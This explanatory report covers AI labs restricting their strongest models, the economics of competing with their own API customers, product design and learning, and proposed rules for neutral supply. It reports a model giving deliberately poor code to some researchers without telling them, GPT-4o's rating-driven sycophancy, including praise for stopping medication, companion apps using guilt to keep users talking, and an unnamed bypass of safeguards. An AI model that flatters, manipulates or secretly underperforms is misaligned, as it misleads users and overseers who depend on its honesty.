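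The secrecy caused most of the anger. A researcher testing a new training method could have received deliberately poor code, seen the test fail, and concluded that the method didn't work. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Lambert objected less to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notified users when triggered. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them and calls their use consistent with the company's views.

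Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to who could still use the model's full abilities. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its top model for that work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic's policy did the reverse by letting its own researchers keep the help it denied to others.

Within two days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. Flagged requests in its apps would now switch openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusing. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

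Customers soon lost both models for a different reason. Someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. Startups that had moved to Fable 5 in its first weeks had to switch models again. Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

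The limits on building rival models probably still apply. Anthropic's help pages still listed them for Fable models in September, and its API documentation includes "frontier_llm" among the reasons for refusing a request. However, the product page for Fable 5.2, released in November, mentions only the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

After a refusal, most of Anthropic's apps automatically switch to a weaker model, but API customers have to set this up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A startup that doesn't will show its users an error where Anthropic's app would have shown an answer. The startup may also pay for the refusal, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those about biology and building AI models. Anthropic does this to discourage organised attempts to get around its safeguards.

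### Three reasons to restrict access

Labs usually say they withhold their strongest models to prevent misuse. They also want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Suppose a rival buys a million answers to programming questions from Fable 5.2, with 500 tokens in each question and 2,000 in each answer. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the rival would pay only $84,000.

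Distillation is also a safety problem if the copy gains dangerous abilities but has no safeguards. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to train competing models this way. But a former Anthropic researcher said preventing distillation completely was basically impossible, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of an August 2026 report by The Information. A request made for distillation can look exactly like one from a programmer who needs the answer.

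Some developers suspect that Anthropic also wants to keep its best technology for its own products. Each reason predicts a different pattern of access:

| Reason | Who loses access | Abilities affected | The lab's own products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anyone the lab hasn't checked, competitor or not | Dangerous ones, such as hacking | Same limits, unless the product itself prevents misuse |
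| Preventing distillation | Companies that train models, and accounts that collect answers in bulk | Any ability worth copying | Similar limits, because people can copy a product's answers too |
| Favouring first-party products | Companies with competing products | Any that improve the lab's product, such as contract review | No limits |

Glasswing mostly fits the misuse pattern. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, which trains rival models, and to Microsoft, which sells a rival coding tool. It also widened access over time and cut the price. Approved customers now pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as everyone pays for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic isn't charging extra for the restricted abilities.

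The limits on building AI models don't fit neatly into the table. They affect companies that train models, as measures against distillation would, but they block engineering help rather than bulk copying. They may protect Anthropic's lead as a lab, whatever their effect on safety. They do little to protect its legal tool, because a startup that only writes instructions for Claude doesn't need to design a chip. The limits could affect Harvey more because, like Cursor, it has begun training its own models.

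Fable 5's launch terms are evidence against favouritism. API customers had full access from the first day. Claude subscribers were to have it at no extra cost only until 22 June, and would then need to buy credits until Anthropic had more computing capacity.

Anthropic's Claude Security is the best example of a lab building a product on a model that it restricts for outside developers. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Claude Security ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to every customer on Claude's Enterprise plan, while only approved people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the scanner now runs on Mythos 5.2. A bank can therefore benefit from Mythos through Claude Security without applying for access, but a startup that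 wants to build a competing scanner on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval.

This difference may have a good safety reason, since a scanner that only suggests fixes gives criminals less help than a model that will also plan an attack. Fable has let all customers search source code for flaws since version 5.1, so a startup can build a scanner without Mythos. But a startup could restrict its scanner the same way Anthropic restricts its own. If Anthropic approved companies that only defend their own systems and rejected those that sell competing scanners, protecting Claude Security would be the more likely reason.

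### Why competition in older models may not help

Besanson extends his economic model of how labs treat their rivals to cover restricted AI models, using two measures. The tier gap, *τ*, is the difference in score between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, divided by the restricted model's score. If they score 80 and 60, *τ* is 20/80, or 0.25. Partner exclusivity, *κ*, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

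The lab's gain from excluding customers rises with both the tier gap and the share of customers excluded. If either is zero, the lab gains nothing.

For Mythos Preview, Besanson estimates a *τ* of 0.25–0.40 in cybersecurity and a *κ* of about 0.95, based on about 12 partners. By his own definition, *κ* should be much closer to 1, because even the roughly 50 initial partners were less than 0.02% of Anthropic's business customers. Multiplying *τ* by 1 instead of 0.95 hardly changes his result. Outside cybersecurity, the gap nearly closed in June, when Fable 5 made most of Mythos 5's abilities available to everyone.

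His demand formula can show why a restricted model is valuable. Suppose a lab and a startup each sell a contract-review tool. A tool's value to a buyer, *v*, is its quality minus its price, and its share of potential buyers is:

share = *e*^*v* / (1 + the sum of *e*^*v* for both tools)

The 1 stands for people who buy neither tool. A tool built on the general model has a quality of 3, and one built on the restricted model has a quality of 4, so *τ* is 0.25. Both tools have a price of 2. The lab earns $50 from each user of its own tool and $20 from the tokens each of the startup's users consumes.

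| Model in the startup's tool | Lab's share | Startup's share | Lab's profit per 100 potential buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's strongest model | 47% | 47% | $3,278 |
| The lab's older model | 67% | 24% | $3,816 |
| Another lab's older model, quality 3 | 67% | 24% | $3,326 |
| Another lab's strong model, quality 3.7 | 53% | 39% | $2,665 |

In the first row the lab sells the startup its strongest model, and in the others it keeps that model for its own tool. If the startup stays with the lab's older model, the lab's profit rises by about a sixth.

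Competition between sellers of older models can lower prices or let the startup switch labs, but the startup's tool still has a quality of 3. The lab loses its $20 on each of the startup's users but still earns slightly more than it would by selling its strongest model. Besanson therefore says ordinary competition in older models doesn't remove the advantage.

He also says the advantage lasts for as long as the lab chooses not to release the model, but that is true only if no other lab sells one nearly as good. In the last row, another lab sells one, and the first lab earns about a fifth less than it would by selling its own. In the example, prices are fixed and the lab has no other API customers. A lab that withheld a model from everyone would also lose sales to companies that don't compete with it.

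Besanson's account covers only what the lab gains, but he accepts that a restriction can benefit society if it prevents enough harm. He also notes that Anthropic published its reasons for restricting Mythos Preview, included competitors among its partners, and promised wider release once it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept much of that promise two months later with Fable 5.

### Will labs stop selling their best models?

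The Decoder reported that Martin Casado, a Cursor investor and board member, predicted in April 2026 that only the companies that make the most powerful models would eventually have access to them, while everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. His stake in Cursor gave him a reason to warn about this. Lambert's prediction that labs will let their API businesses decline is less extreme, since it allows for years of continued sales.

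Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* bases a similar forecast on how far ahead a lab is. A lab with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup. Evenly matched labs should compete on products. A lab with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model to itself and build products that rivals can't match with older models.

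But customers can also replace a model most easily when its lead is narrow. In Anthropic's own comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. If Anthropic withheld Fable, many application companies could buy a comparable model elsewhere. Withholding would work better if all the leading labs did it, but each would then be tempted to sell to the customers the others had turned away.

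Quinn Slack, chief executive of the coding startup Amp and a longtime Anthropic customer, told The Information that a single winner among the labs could "push around and stomp their customers". Amp's best protection against this is having another lab compete for its business.

Labs would also give up a lot of revenue. API sales may supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and Big Technology concedes that withholding the best models would probably destroy the API business just as labs prepare to sell shares. It also quotes Sam Altman, who rejected the idea and said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". Altman didn't keep his reported promise to launch no products beyond ChatGPT, so OpenAI's need for revenue is probably a better reason than his statement to expect it to keep selling its best models to developers.

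The Information's August report adds that Anthropic would face a major antitrust investigation if it used its position in the API market to hold back competitors, according to 龙. That risk would be greatest when withholding models was most profitable, because both depend on customers having no alternative supplier.

So far, labs have kept selling models to outside developers. Anthropic has released two new versions of Fable through its API since that report, and cut the price by a fifth with the second. As of early December 2026, any developer can buy Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also sells the cheaper Opus 5.5. It offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved security and life-science organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI supplies its GPT-6 models, including Astra, even to Grok Build. Google sells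 its Gemini models to outside developers.

Access is more likely to narrow for particular abilities, or for the first months after a model is finished. The Trump administration has reportedly pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages and approve customers one by one. The labs don't have to apply the same limits to their own products. A lab's security tool could therefore use a new model months before most startups could buy access to that model, even if the lab had restricted it only for safety.

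## How product design shapes what people do with AI

Two companies can build very different products on the same model. A student with an essay to write on banning cars from city centres could ask a general chatbot for 800 words and get them within a minute. A tutoring application might respond to the same request by asking the student what a shopkeeper would say against the ban.

The difference comes from the harness and the interface. The table shows choices that two such products might make.

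| Design choice | General chat window | Essay tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Default response to "write my essay" | Writes it | Asks for the student's main claim |
| Memory | The student's tastes and earlier chats | Past drafts and repeated mistakes |
| Tone | Warm and quick to praise | Friendly, but points out the weak paragraph |
| Suggested next step | "Shall I make it more formal?" | "Find a fact that supports this sentence" |
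| Permissions | Can search the web and produce a finished document | Can comment on the draft but not edit it |
| Payment | A subscription or advertising | The school pays for each pupil |

A determined student can still get a finished essay by opening another browser tab, so the design mainly changes which action takes the least effort.

### A tutor that withholds answers

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) compared two such designs using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twenty-four students wrote a short essay on whether to study what interests you or what leads to a job. Eight wrote alone, and eight could chat with the model freely. The other eight could ask it at most three questions. For them, the model was instructed to give only general guidance, and its answers were limited to 100 words.

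Five of the eight students with the restricted assistant said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited chat. The restricted group also asked for larger changes. Of its prompts, 35% asked for major revisions and 20% for minor ones, while 36% of the unlimited group's prompts asked for minor revisions. Grades did not clearly differ. Students with unlimited chat took about 30 minutes on average, longer than the 22.5 minutes for students without AI.

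The pilot was so small that three students account for the whole gap in ownership. It also changed the instructions and the cap on questions at the same time, and it didn't test what the students could write afterwards without help.

A much larger experiment did test this, though in mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students either one of two tools built on GPT-4 or no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions meant to protect learning, and gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI.

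GPT Tutor removed most of that harm, so a company that only writes instructions for someone else's model can change what its users learn. But students who used the tutor ended up doing about as well as those who had no AI, despite doing far better in practice. Because the tutor also contained the teachers' hints, the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from withholding answers.

Ordinary chat doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. About 70% of those with access used AI. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without on a test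 immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays a week later, when nobody could use AI.

How the students used AI seems to have mattered. From the chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of AI users as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work. Students who had AI do the work handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is weak, because the students chose how to use AI and the 9% was probably fewer than ten people. Still, an AI tutor that refuses to draft anything would have protected that small group, while being somewhat less convenient for the larger group, which was using a general chat window sensibly.

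Students have an immediate reason to prefer a general chat window, because the essay they hand in may look better. In *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, an eight-week study of 168 Chinese undergraduates, Chen (2026) found that essays written with unrestricted AI help scored 0.21 points higher than those written with limited help and required reflection. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only two classes.

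An AI tutor can also help without withholding every answer. *AI in the Writing Process* (2025) describes a randomised trial comparing a chat-based writing assistant with Script&Shift, which has separate AI tools for different parts of the writing process. Script&Shift's users did more to develop their ideas as they wrote and felt more in control.

OpenAI has built an optional tutor called study mode into ChatGPT. OpenAI says it runs on custom instructions, written with teachers and scientists, that tell the model to guide students and check their understanding. OpenAI then ran a randomised study with over 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, and called the early results encouraging. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is more sceptical, noting that study mode outperformed traditional methods only in microeconomics and that OpenAI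 had devised a new measure of learning for its own product.

Students can turn study mode off, and are most likely to do so the night before a deadline. A school that buys a separate tutor can at least make it the only tool available in class. OpenAI plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models, according to *Introducing study mode*. If it does, every company that buys those models will get some of OpenAI's ideas about teaching, including companies whose customers want a draft written for them.

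### What people do in different channels

Usage records cover far more people than experiments do, but people choose which product to use, so a difference in how two products are used may come from their users rather than their design. The records also differ in what they count.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, is the main study of ChatGPT use. They used language models to classify messages from more than a million conversations on consumer accounts, so that no person read them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, programming 4.2%, and games and role-play 0.4%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate text they had supplied.

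Usage is very different at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from outside applications and individual developers to hundreds of models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of its traffic in *State of AI*, using Google's text classifier to sort a small sample of prompts into topics. By late 2025, programming accounted for more than half of all tokens. On open-weight models, role-play accounted for 52% of tokens.

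Part of this contrast comes from counting tokens instead of messages. Coding prompts on OpenRouter averaged more than 20,000 tokens. If one request in ten is a coding prompt of 20,000 tokens and the other nine are essay questions of 1,000 tokens each, coding makes up 69% of tokens. Role-play also produces long conversations. But the gap between 0.4% and 52% is too large for the difference in units to explain all of it. People who want a fictional companion probably go to applications designed for it, often built on open-weight models that refuse fewer requests. OpenRouter's data also exclude companies that buy directly from a lab, so they don't represent third-party applications as a whole.

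Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, compares how people use Claude across the company's own channels. Claude classifies the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. The reports call a conversation "automation" when the user gives Claude a task with little input of their own, or only feeds back results and corrections. They call it "augmentation" when the user and Claude work through the task together or the user is trying to learn.

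In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of API use was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, the chat product. The strictest form of delegation, a single instruction to do the whole task, made up 39% of Claude.ai conversations. By February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai had reached 53%, up one percentage point from November, according to PPC Land. Automation had also fallen sharply in the API, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, which sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API.

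That fall may be weak evidence about outside applications. Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, now supplies a large share of the API traffic in the company's sample, and it splits one coding job into many small calls that the classifier treats as separate tasks. The sample also leaves out Claude use through other companies' clouds, so it misses many products built by Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic's June 2026 report has the best comparison of designs. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork. About a third of the gap came from people making different things, and the rest came from people leaving more to Claude when making the same things. For example, when the output was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while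 the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

Claude Code users also choose the stronger Opus models far more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among sessions on Sonnet, a cheaper model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

Comparing two products that run the same model doesn't control for who uses them, though. Someone who opens a programming tool to write a blog post is probably used to handing work to software. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, women used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations and also delegated less, so the two products attract different people even within one line of work. Anthropic could measure the effect of design by giving randomly chosen users a chat window that behaves more like Claude Code and seeing whether they delegate more.

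Users override some defaults. Sonnet was the default for paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, but Opus handled 51% of their use. Its share was 55% for coding tasks and 45% for educational ones. API customers matched the model to the task more closely. For each extra $10 an hour that a task would earn a worker, Opus's share rose by 2.8 percentage points in the API and 1.5 on Claude.ai. A developer chooses a model once for thousands of requests, so the choice is worth more thought.

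### GPT-4o learns to flatter

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people for stopping their medication. OpenAI later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

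OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For this update, it had added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

For example, suppose a student asks a model whether an essay is good. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for three-quarters of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.25 to 6.75. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. In this example, the model is rewarded for flattery whenever users' ratings get more than a third of the weight, even if nobody decided that it should flatter people.

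A few expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so it went ahead. On 27 April it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI thought that changes in how the model used memory and newer data might also have contributed.

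GPT-4o was unusually warm, and many people grew attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested on Reddit and X under the tag #keep4o, some saying they had lost a friend and others a writing partner. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and Sam Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

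OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and users protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which at ChatGPT's size is hundreds of thousands of people. Only subscribers could choose it by then, so the figure doesn't show how its former users felt.

Because OpenAI owned both the model and the product, ratings from the product could change the model's behaviour for everyone at once. The same arrangement let OpenAI notice the problem and begin to reverse it in three days. An outside company can also write instructions that make a model flatter people, but these affect only its own users. Application companies also had some protection in April, because OpenAI's API offers dated model versions that don't change. A tutoring company using one would not have received the update.

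Selling only an API wouldn't remove the pressure to make models that flatter users, because labs also train on people's comparisons of answers, and application companies tend to buy models their customers like. A student can rate an answer as soon as it appears, but that rating can't show how well the student writes a month later. Even a lasting preference can be hard to interpret. Some of the people who protested the loss of GPT-4o may have missed the behaviour OpenAI was trying to reduce.

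### Who profits from another hour

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with logged-in American adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By late October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model uses several turns of conversation to infer what a person wants, and that the system then auctions the sponsored space.

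OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private from advertisers. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents the ads as a way to pay for free access. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $1 billion in August, $2 billion before the winter holidays, and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The last figure reflects a seasonal peak, and even the $2 billion rate is only about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, or less than $2 a year for each weekly user.

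Advertising can change a product even if it doesn't change the answers. Suppose each message costs OpenAI half a cent to answer and brings in 0.8 cents from ads. If a free user goes from 200 messages a month to 400, OpenAI's profit from that user doubles from $0.60 to $1.20. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month does the same, OpenAI's profit from them falls from $19 to $18. So OpenAI gains when a free user asks a follow-up question, but it mainly needs the subscriber not to cancel.

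OpenAI has said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Outside researchers could test part of this claim by sending the same questions from accounts with and without ads, then comparing the length of the answers and the number of suggested next steps. This comparison would not reveal an incentive that shaped both versions equally.

Anthropic took the opposite position a few days before OpenAI's test began. In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), it promised that Claude would carry no ads or sponsored links, and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It left open the possibility of changing its approach, but said it would explain its reasons if it did. Rijo notes that Anthropic was still keeping the promise when it filed to sell shares in October. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far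 fewer free users to support.

Other ways of charging also distort design. A company that charges by the token earns more when an agent takes ten steps instead of five, although a customer who notices the bill may leave. A flat subscription gives the seller a reason to shorten answers or use a cheaper model. A writing tutor funded by subscriptions loses revenue when a student learns to write well and leaves, just as one funded by ads would. A school that pays per pupil and renews only if the pupils' writing improves comes closer to paying for learning.

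Leaving products to outside companies doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking, and some companion apps depend on doing so. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something by leaving, and in experiments these tactics kept people chatting longer. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, didn't use them, so a companion app can work without them.

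### One designer or many

The hints in GPT Tutor illustrate what outside designers can contribute. Teachers knew where their pupils would go wrong on a particular problem, and OpenAI would have had no reason to find out. A lab could hire teachers, as OpenAI did for study mode, but it would still have to choose one set of instructions for students in both Ankara and Ohio, or build a product with so many settings that few people would change them.

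People also disagree about what a good tool does. One teacher may want the essay tutor never to write a sentence, while a student with dyslexia may need it to turn spoken notes into paragraphs. Some adults want a companion chatbot to be warm, and others find that tone unbearable. No default can suit them all, but if there are several products, the teacher and the student can each choose one that does what they want without having to persuade OpenAI to change its own.

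Being able to switch products helps people less when their immediate wishes conflict with their longer-term interests. A student who dislikes the tutor's questions can switch to a chatbot that writes the essay. Competition for students may then reward the product that teaches them least, whoever builds it. Competition works better when a school or parent chooses the product, or when users can judge the results themselves. Switching also gets harder as a product stores more about a person, which is the kind of lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur worry about.

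Labs know things about their models that outside designers have to discover for themselves. OpenAI learned from GPT-4o how ratings, memory and training can combine to produce flattery. A company that had built an essay tutor on the model would have seen only that its tutor had started praising too much. A lab can also correct the model itself. But labs can share much of what they know. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o episode, and a lab can give customers its tests for sycophancy along with the model.

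It is also easier to know whom to blame when one company makes both the model and the product. If ChatGPT tells a student that a terrible essay is brilliant, OpenAI is responsible, because it trained the model and set the product's tone. If another company's tutoring app does the same using OpenAI's model, that company can blame the model, and OpenAI can blame the app's instructions. Having one responsible company helps most with faults that appear in every product, such as flattery or bad responses to people in crisis. It helps less with decisions such as whether a tutor should draft a paragraph, where the company is more likely to go wrong because it doesn't know the particular classroom.

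The two sides of this argument therefore concern somewhat different decisions. The evidence on learning favours leaving instructions and teaching material to outside designers. The GPT-4o episode shows why the lab has to do much of the work on a model's basic tone and its response to long conversations, and how many people a single mistake can affect.

### Other companies' applications inside ChatGPT

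OpenAI also lets outside companies build apps that people use inside ChatGPT. It introduced these apps in October 2025 with partners including Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Spotify and Zillow, and opened submissions to other developers that December. A user can type an app's name at the start of a message, or ChatGPT can suggest one during a conversation.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which an application company sends requests to a lab's model. Here, the outside company runs a server with a list of tools and a description of when to use each one. ChatGPT's model uses the descriptions to determine whether to call a tool, then sends the tool the details it needs. The server returns information and sometimes a small interface, such as a map of flats for sale, which appears in the conversation. The model then writes the rest of the reply.

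An essay-tutoring company could offer its exercises and marking scheme this way. It would reach students where they already work, and wouldn't have to pay for the tokens in their conversations. But it would have much less control than in its own product, because OpenAI would hold the student's account and memory, set the tone, and decide what ads appear on the free plan. The company would see only what ChatGPT sent to its tools, so it might never learn that a student had given up halfway through an exercise.

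The company also couldn't stop ChatGPT from giving the student an answer. Its tool might return a question about the shopkeeper, but the student could type "just write it" in the next message and ChatGPT might comply. The company could improve the material that reached the student, but OpenAI controlled the defaults that most distinguished the tutor from the general chat window. OpenAI would also influence which tutor ChatGPT suggested to a student who hadn't named one, and could recommend its own study mode instead.

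## Rules for labs that supply and compete

No American law clearly stops OpenAI from recommending its own study mode ahead of another company's tutor, or Anthropic from serving Claude Code faster than other companies' coding tools that run on Claude. Most proposals to change this would regulate how labs treat the companies they supply, while still letting labs both supply models and sell their own products.

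### Four remedies

Lawmakers could forbid labs from owning applications, require labs to treat similar customers alike, bar labs' staff who build competing products from seeing customers' data, or help users take their work elsewhere.

| Remedy | What a lab would have to do | How a regulator could find a breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning applications | Sell or close its products | Check who owns what | Losing the benefits of building a model and product together |
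| Equal treatment | Give rivals the same prices, speed, limits and models as its own products | Compare service across accounts, then inspect the lab's records | Audits, and disputes over which customers are similar |
| Data separation | Keep product teams away from rivals' usage data and plans | Check logs of who opened which records | Slower repairs and some duplicated staff |
| Portability | Let users export memory, files and workflows in a usable form | Try moving an account to another product | Building and securing the export tools |

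Banning labs that supply models from selling applications would remove their reason to favour their own products, but it would also force OpenAI to sell or close ChatGPT. Besanson treats a ban as a last resort because it destroys the savings from running both businesses together. Regulators would struggle to define an application, since a plain chat window can review a contract. They would also have to deal with labs' investments in application companies. OpenAI's Startup Fund has a stake in Harvey, so OpenAI could profit from favouring Harvey over other legal startups even if it owned no legal tool.

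Data separation addresses a narrower problem, a lab's use of customers' data to build competing products. If Lovable's usage doubles, Anthropic's billing staff need to know, but the team designing a rival app builder doesn't. A rule against seeing the information is easier to enforce than a rule against using it, because a computer can log who opened Lovable's account, while it is hard to prove where a product manager got an idea. Amazon accepted a similar limit in December 2022, when it settled a European case by promising not to use sellers' private data in its own retail business. The separation is weakest at the top of a company, where one executive may oversee both the API and the products. Safety staff would also need an exception to investigate misuse.

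Portability helps the user rather than the application company. Suppose a law firm wants to move from Anthropic's legal tool to Harvey. It could move its contracts as ordinary files and its preferred wording as text. The workflow that sends each risky clause to the right partner is harder to move because it depends on the names and permissions of the old product's tools. A regulator could test portability by moving a sample account and checking whether risky clauses still reached the same partners.

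Early European experience with portability is encouraging but modest. More than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have used the data-transfer tools that EU law requires of the largest platforms, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Portability wouldn't help a startup that lost access to the model its product runs on, so it can't replace a rule on equal treatment.

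### Two versions of equal treatment

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) sets out the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's rule as a draft law, adapted from a 1934 statute on telephone companies. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to model versions. The lab's own products count as customers, as do companies that it invests in, that invest in it or that partner with it. Anthropic, for example, could not unreasonably favour Claude Code over an outside coding tool, or Amazon, one of its investors, over a smaller customer. It could still charge more for a faster service that was open to everyone.

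The draft also bans some practices outright. A lab could not:

- make customers buy an unrelated product to get the model
- give scarce computing to its own products or partners first
- charge customers for switching labs or using several at once
- use private business information from an application to compete with it

Labs would have to publish all their prices and discounts, as well as their policies on refusing service and on who gets priority when computing is scarce. The priority requirement responds to something that has already happened at the cloud computing stage of the supply chain. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve a partner AI lab.

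Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a shorter and in one respect stricter rule, which would bar a lab from cutting off a customer for competing with it "in other areas". Under this rule, Anthropic could not use its ban on competing products against a legal startup. The rule might not protect xAI, which competes with Anthropic in building models.

Ramzanali and Rajan are too confident when they say their rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not similar to an independent one, or that refusing to supply it was reasonable. A regulator could answer that stronger contract terms would have protected Claude without ending supply, as OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX suggests. The draft defines neither "similarly situated" nor "unreasonable", so courts would decide case by case.

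It also has no minimum size. A two-person company that hosts an open-weight model for a few customers would have the same duties as Google. Neutral Inference, a proposal by Besanson and his colleague Marcelo Celani, avoids this by covering a lab only after a regulator designates it. The regulator would look for three things: many products that depend on the lab and would be costly to move, a lasting advantage over the alternatives, and expansion into products that compete with the lab's customers.

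A designated lab would have three obligations. It would have to give similar outside customers service as good as its own products get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. When its model chooses between tools, the lab would have to record which tools were eligible, which one the model picked, and whether a business relationship affected the choice. These records could show whether ChatGPT steers students towards study mode. The lab would also have to offer similar buyers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with a fast way to resolve disputes. Besanson and Celani want regular audits, temporary orders while a case continues, and penalties based on the lab's revenue from running models.

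In his later paper, Besanson adds a fourth obligation for labs that reserve a stronger model for selected customers. The lab would have to publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for wider release. A restriction that met these three requirements would be presumed lawful. Under this rule, Anthropic would have trouble refusing Mythos to a security company just because that company sold a competing code scanner.

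The later paper changes the test for designation and could make it unworkable. Before the duties apply, a lab must have been measured discriminating, or must have a restricted model without adequate transparency. Besanson finds that Google and OpenAI meet all his criteria, but he calculated their service gaps from equations rather than measuring them. His figures for their restricted models also fall well below his own threshold. Neither lab therefore qualifies yet. A regulator would also need a lab's records to measure discrimination properly, and would be unlikely to get them before designation. The earlier paper's test avoids this problem because it is based on dependence and competition.

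Charging Claude Code the same API price as everyone else wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling subscriptions too cheaply for rivals to match, because Claude Code's payments only move money between two parts of Anthropic. A regulator could test whether Claude Code would cover its costs if it really had to pay API prices, but none of these proposals includes such a test. A $200 subscription would fail if the average subscriber used $260 of Claude at those prices. The lab should be able to deduct from its costs any savings it can document.

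### Testing a slow coding tool

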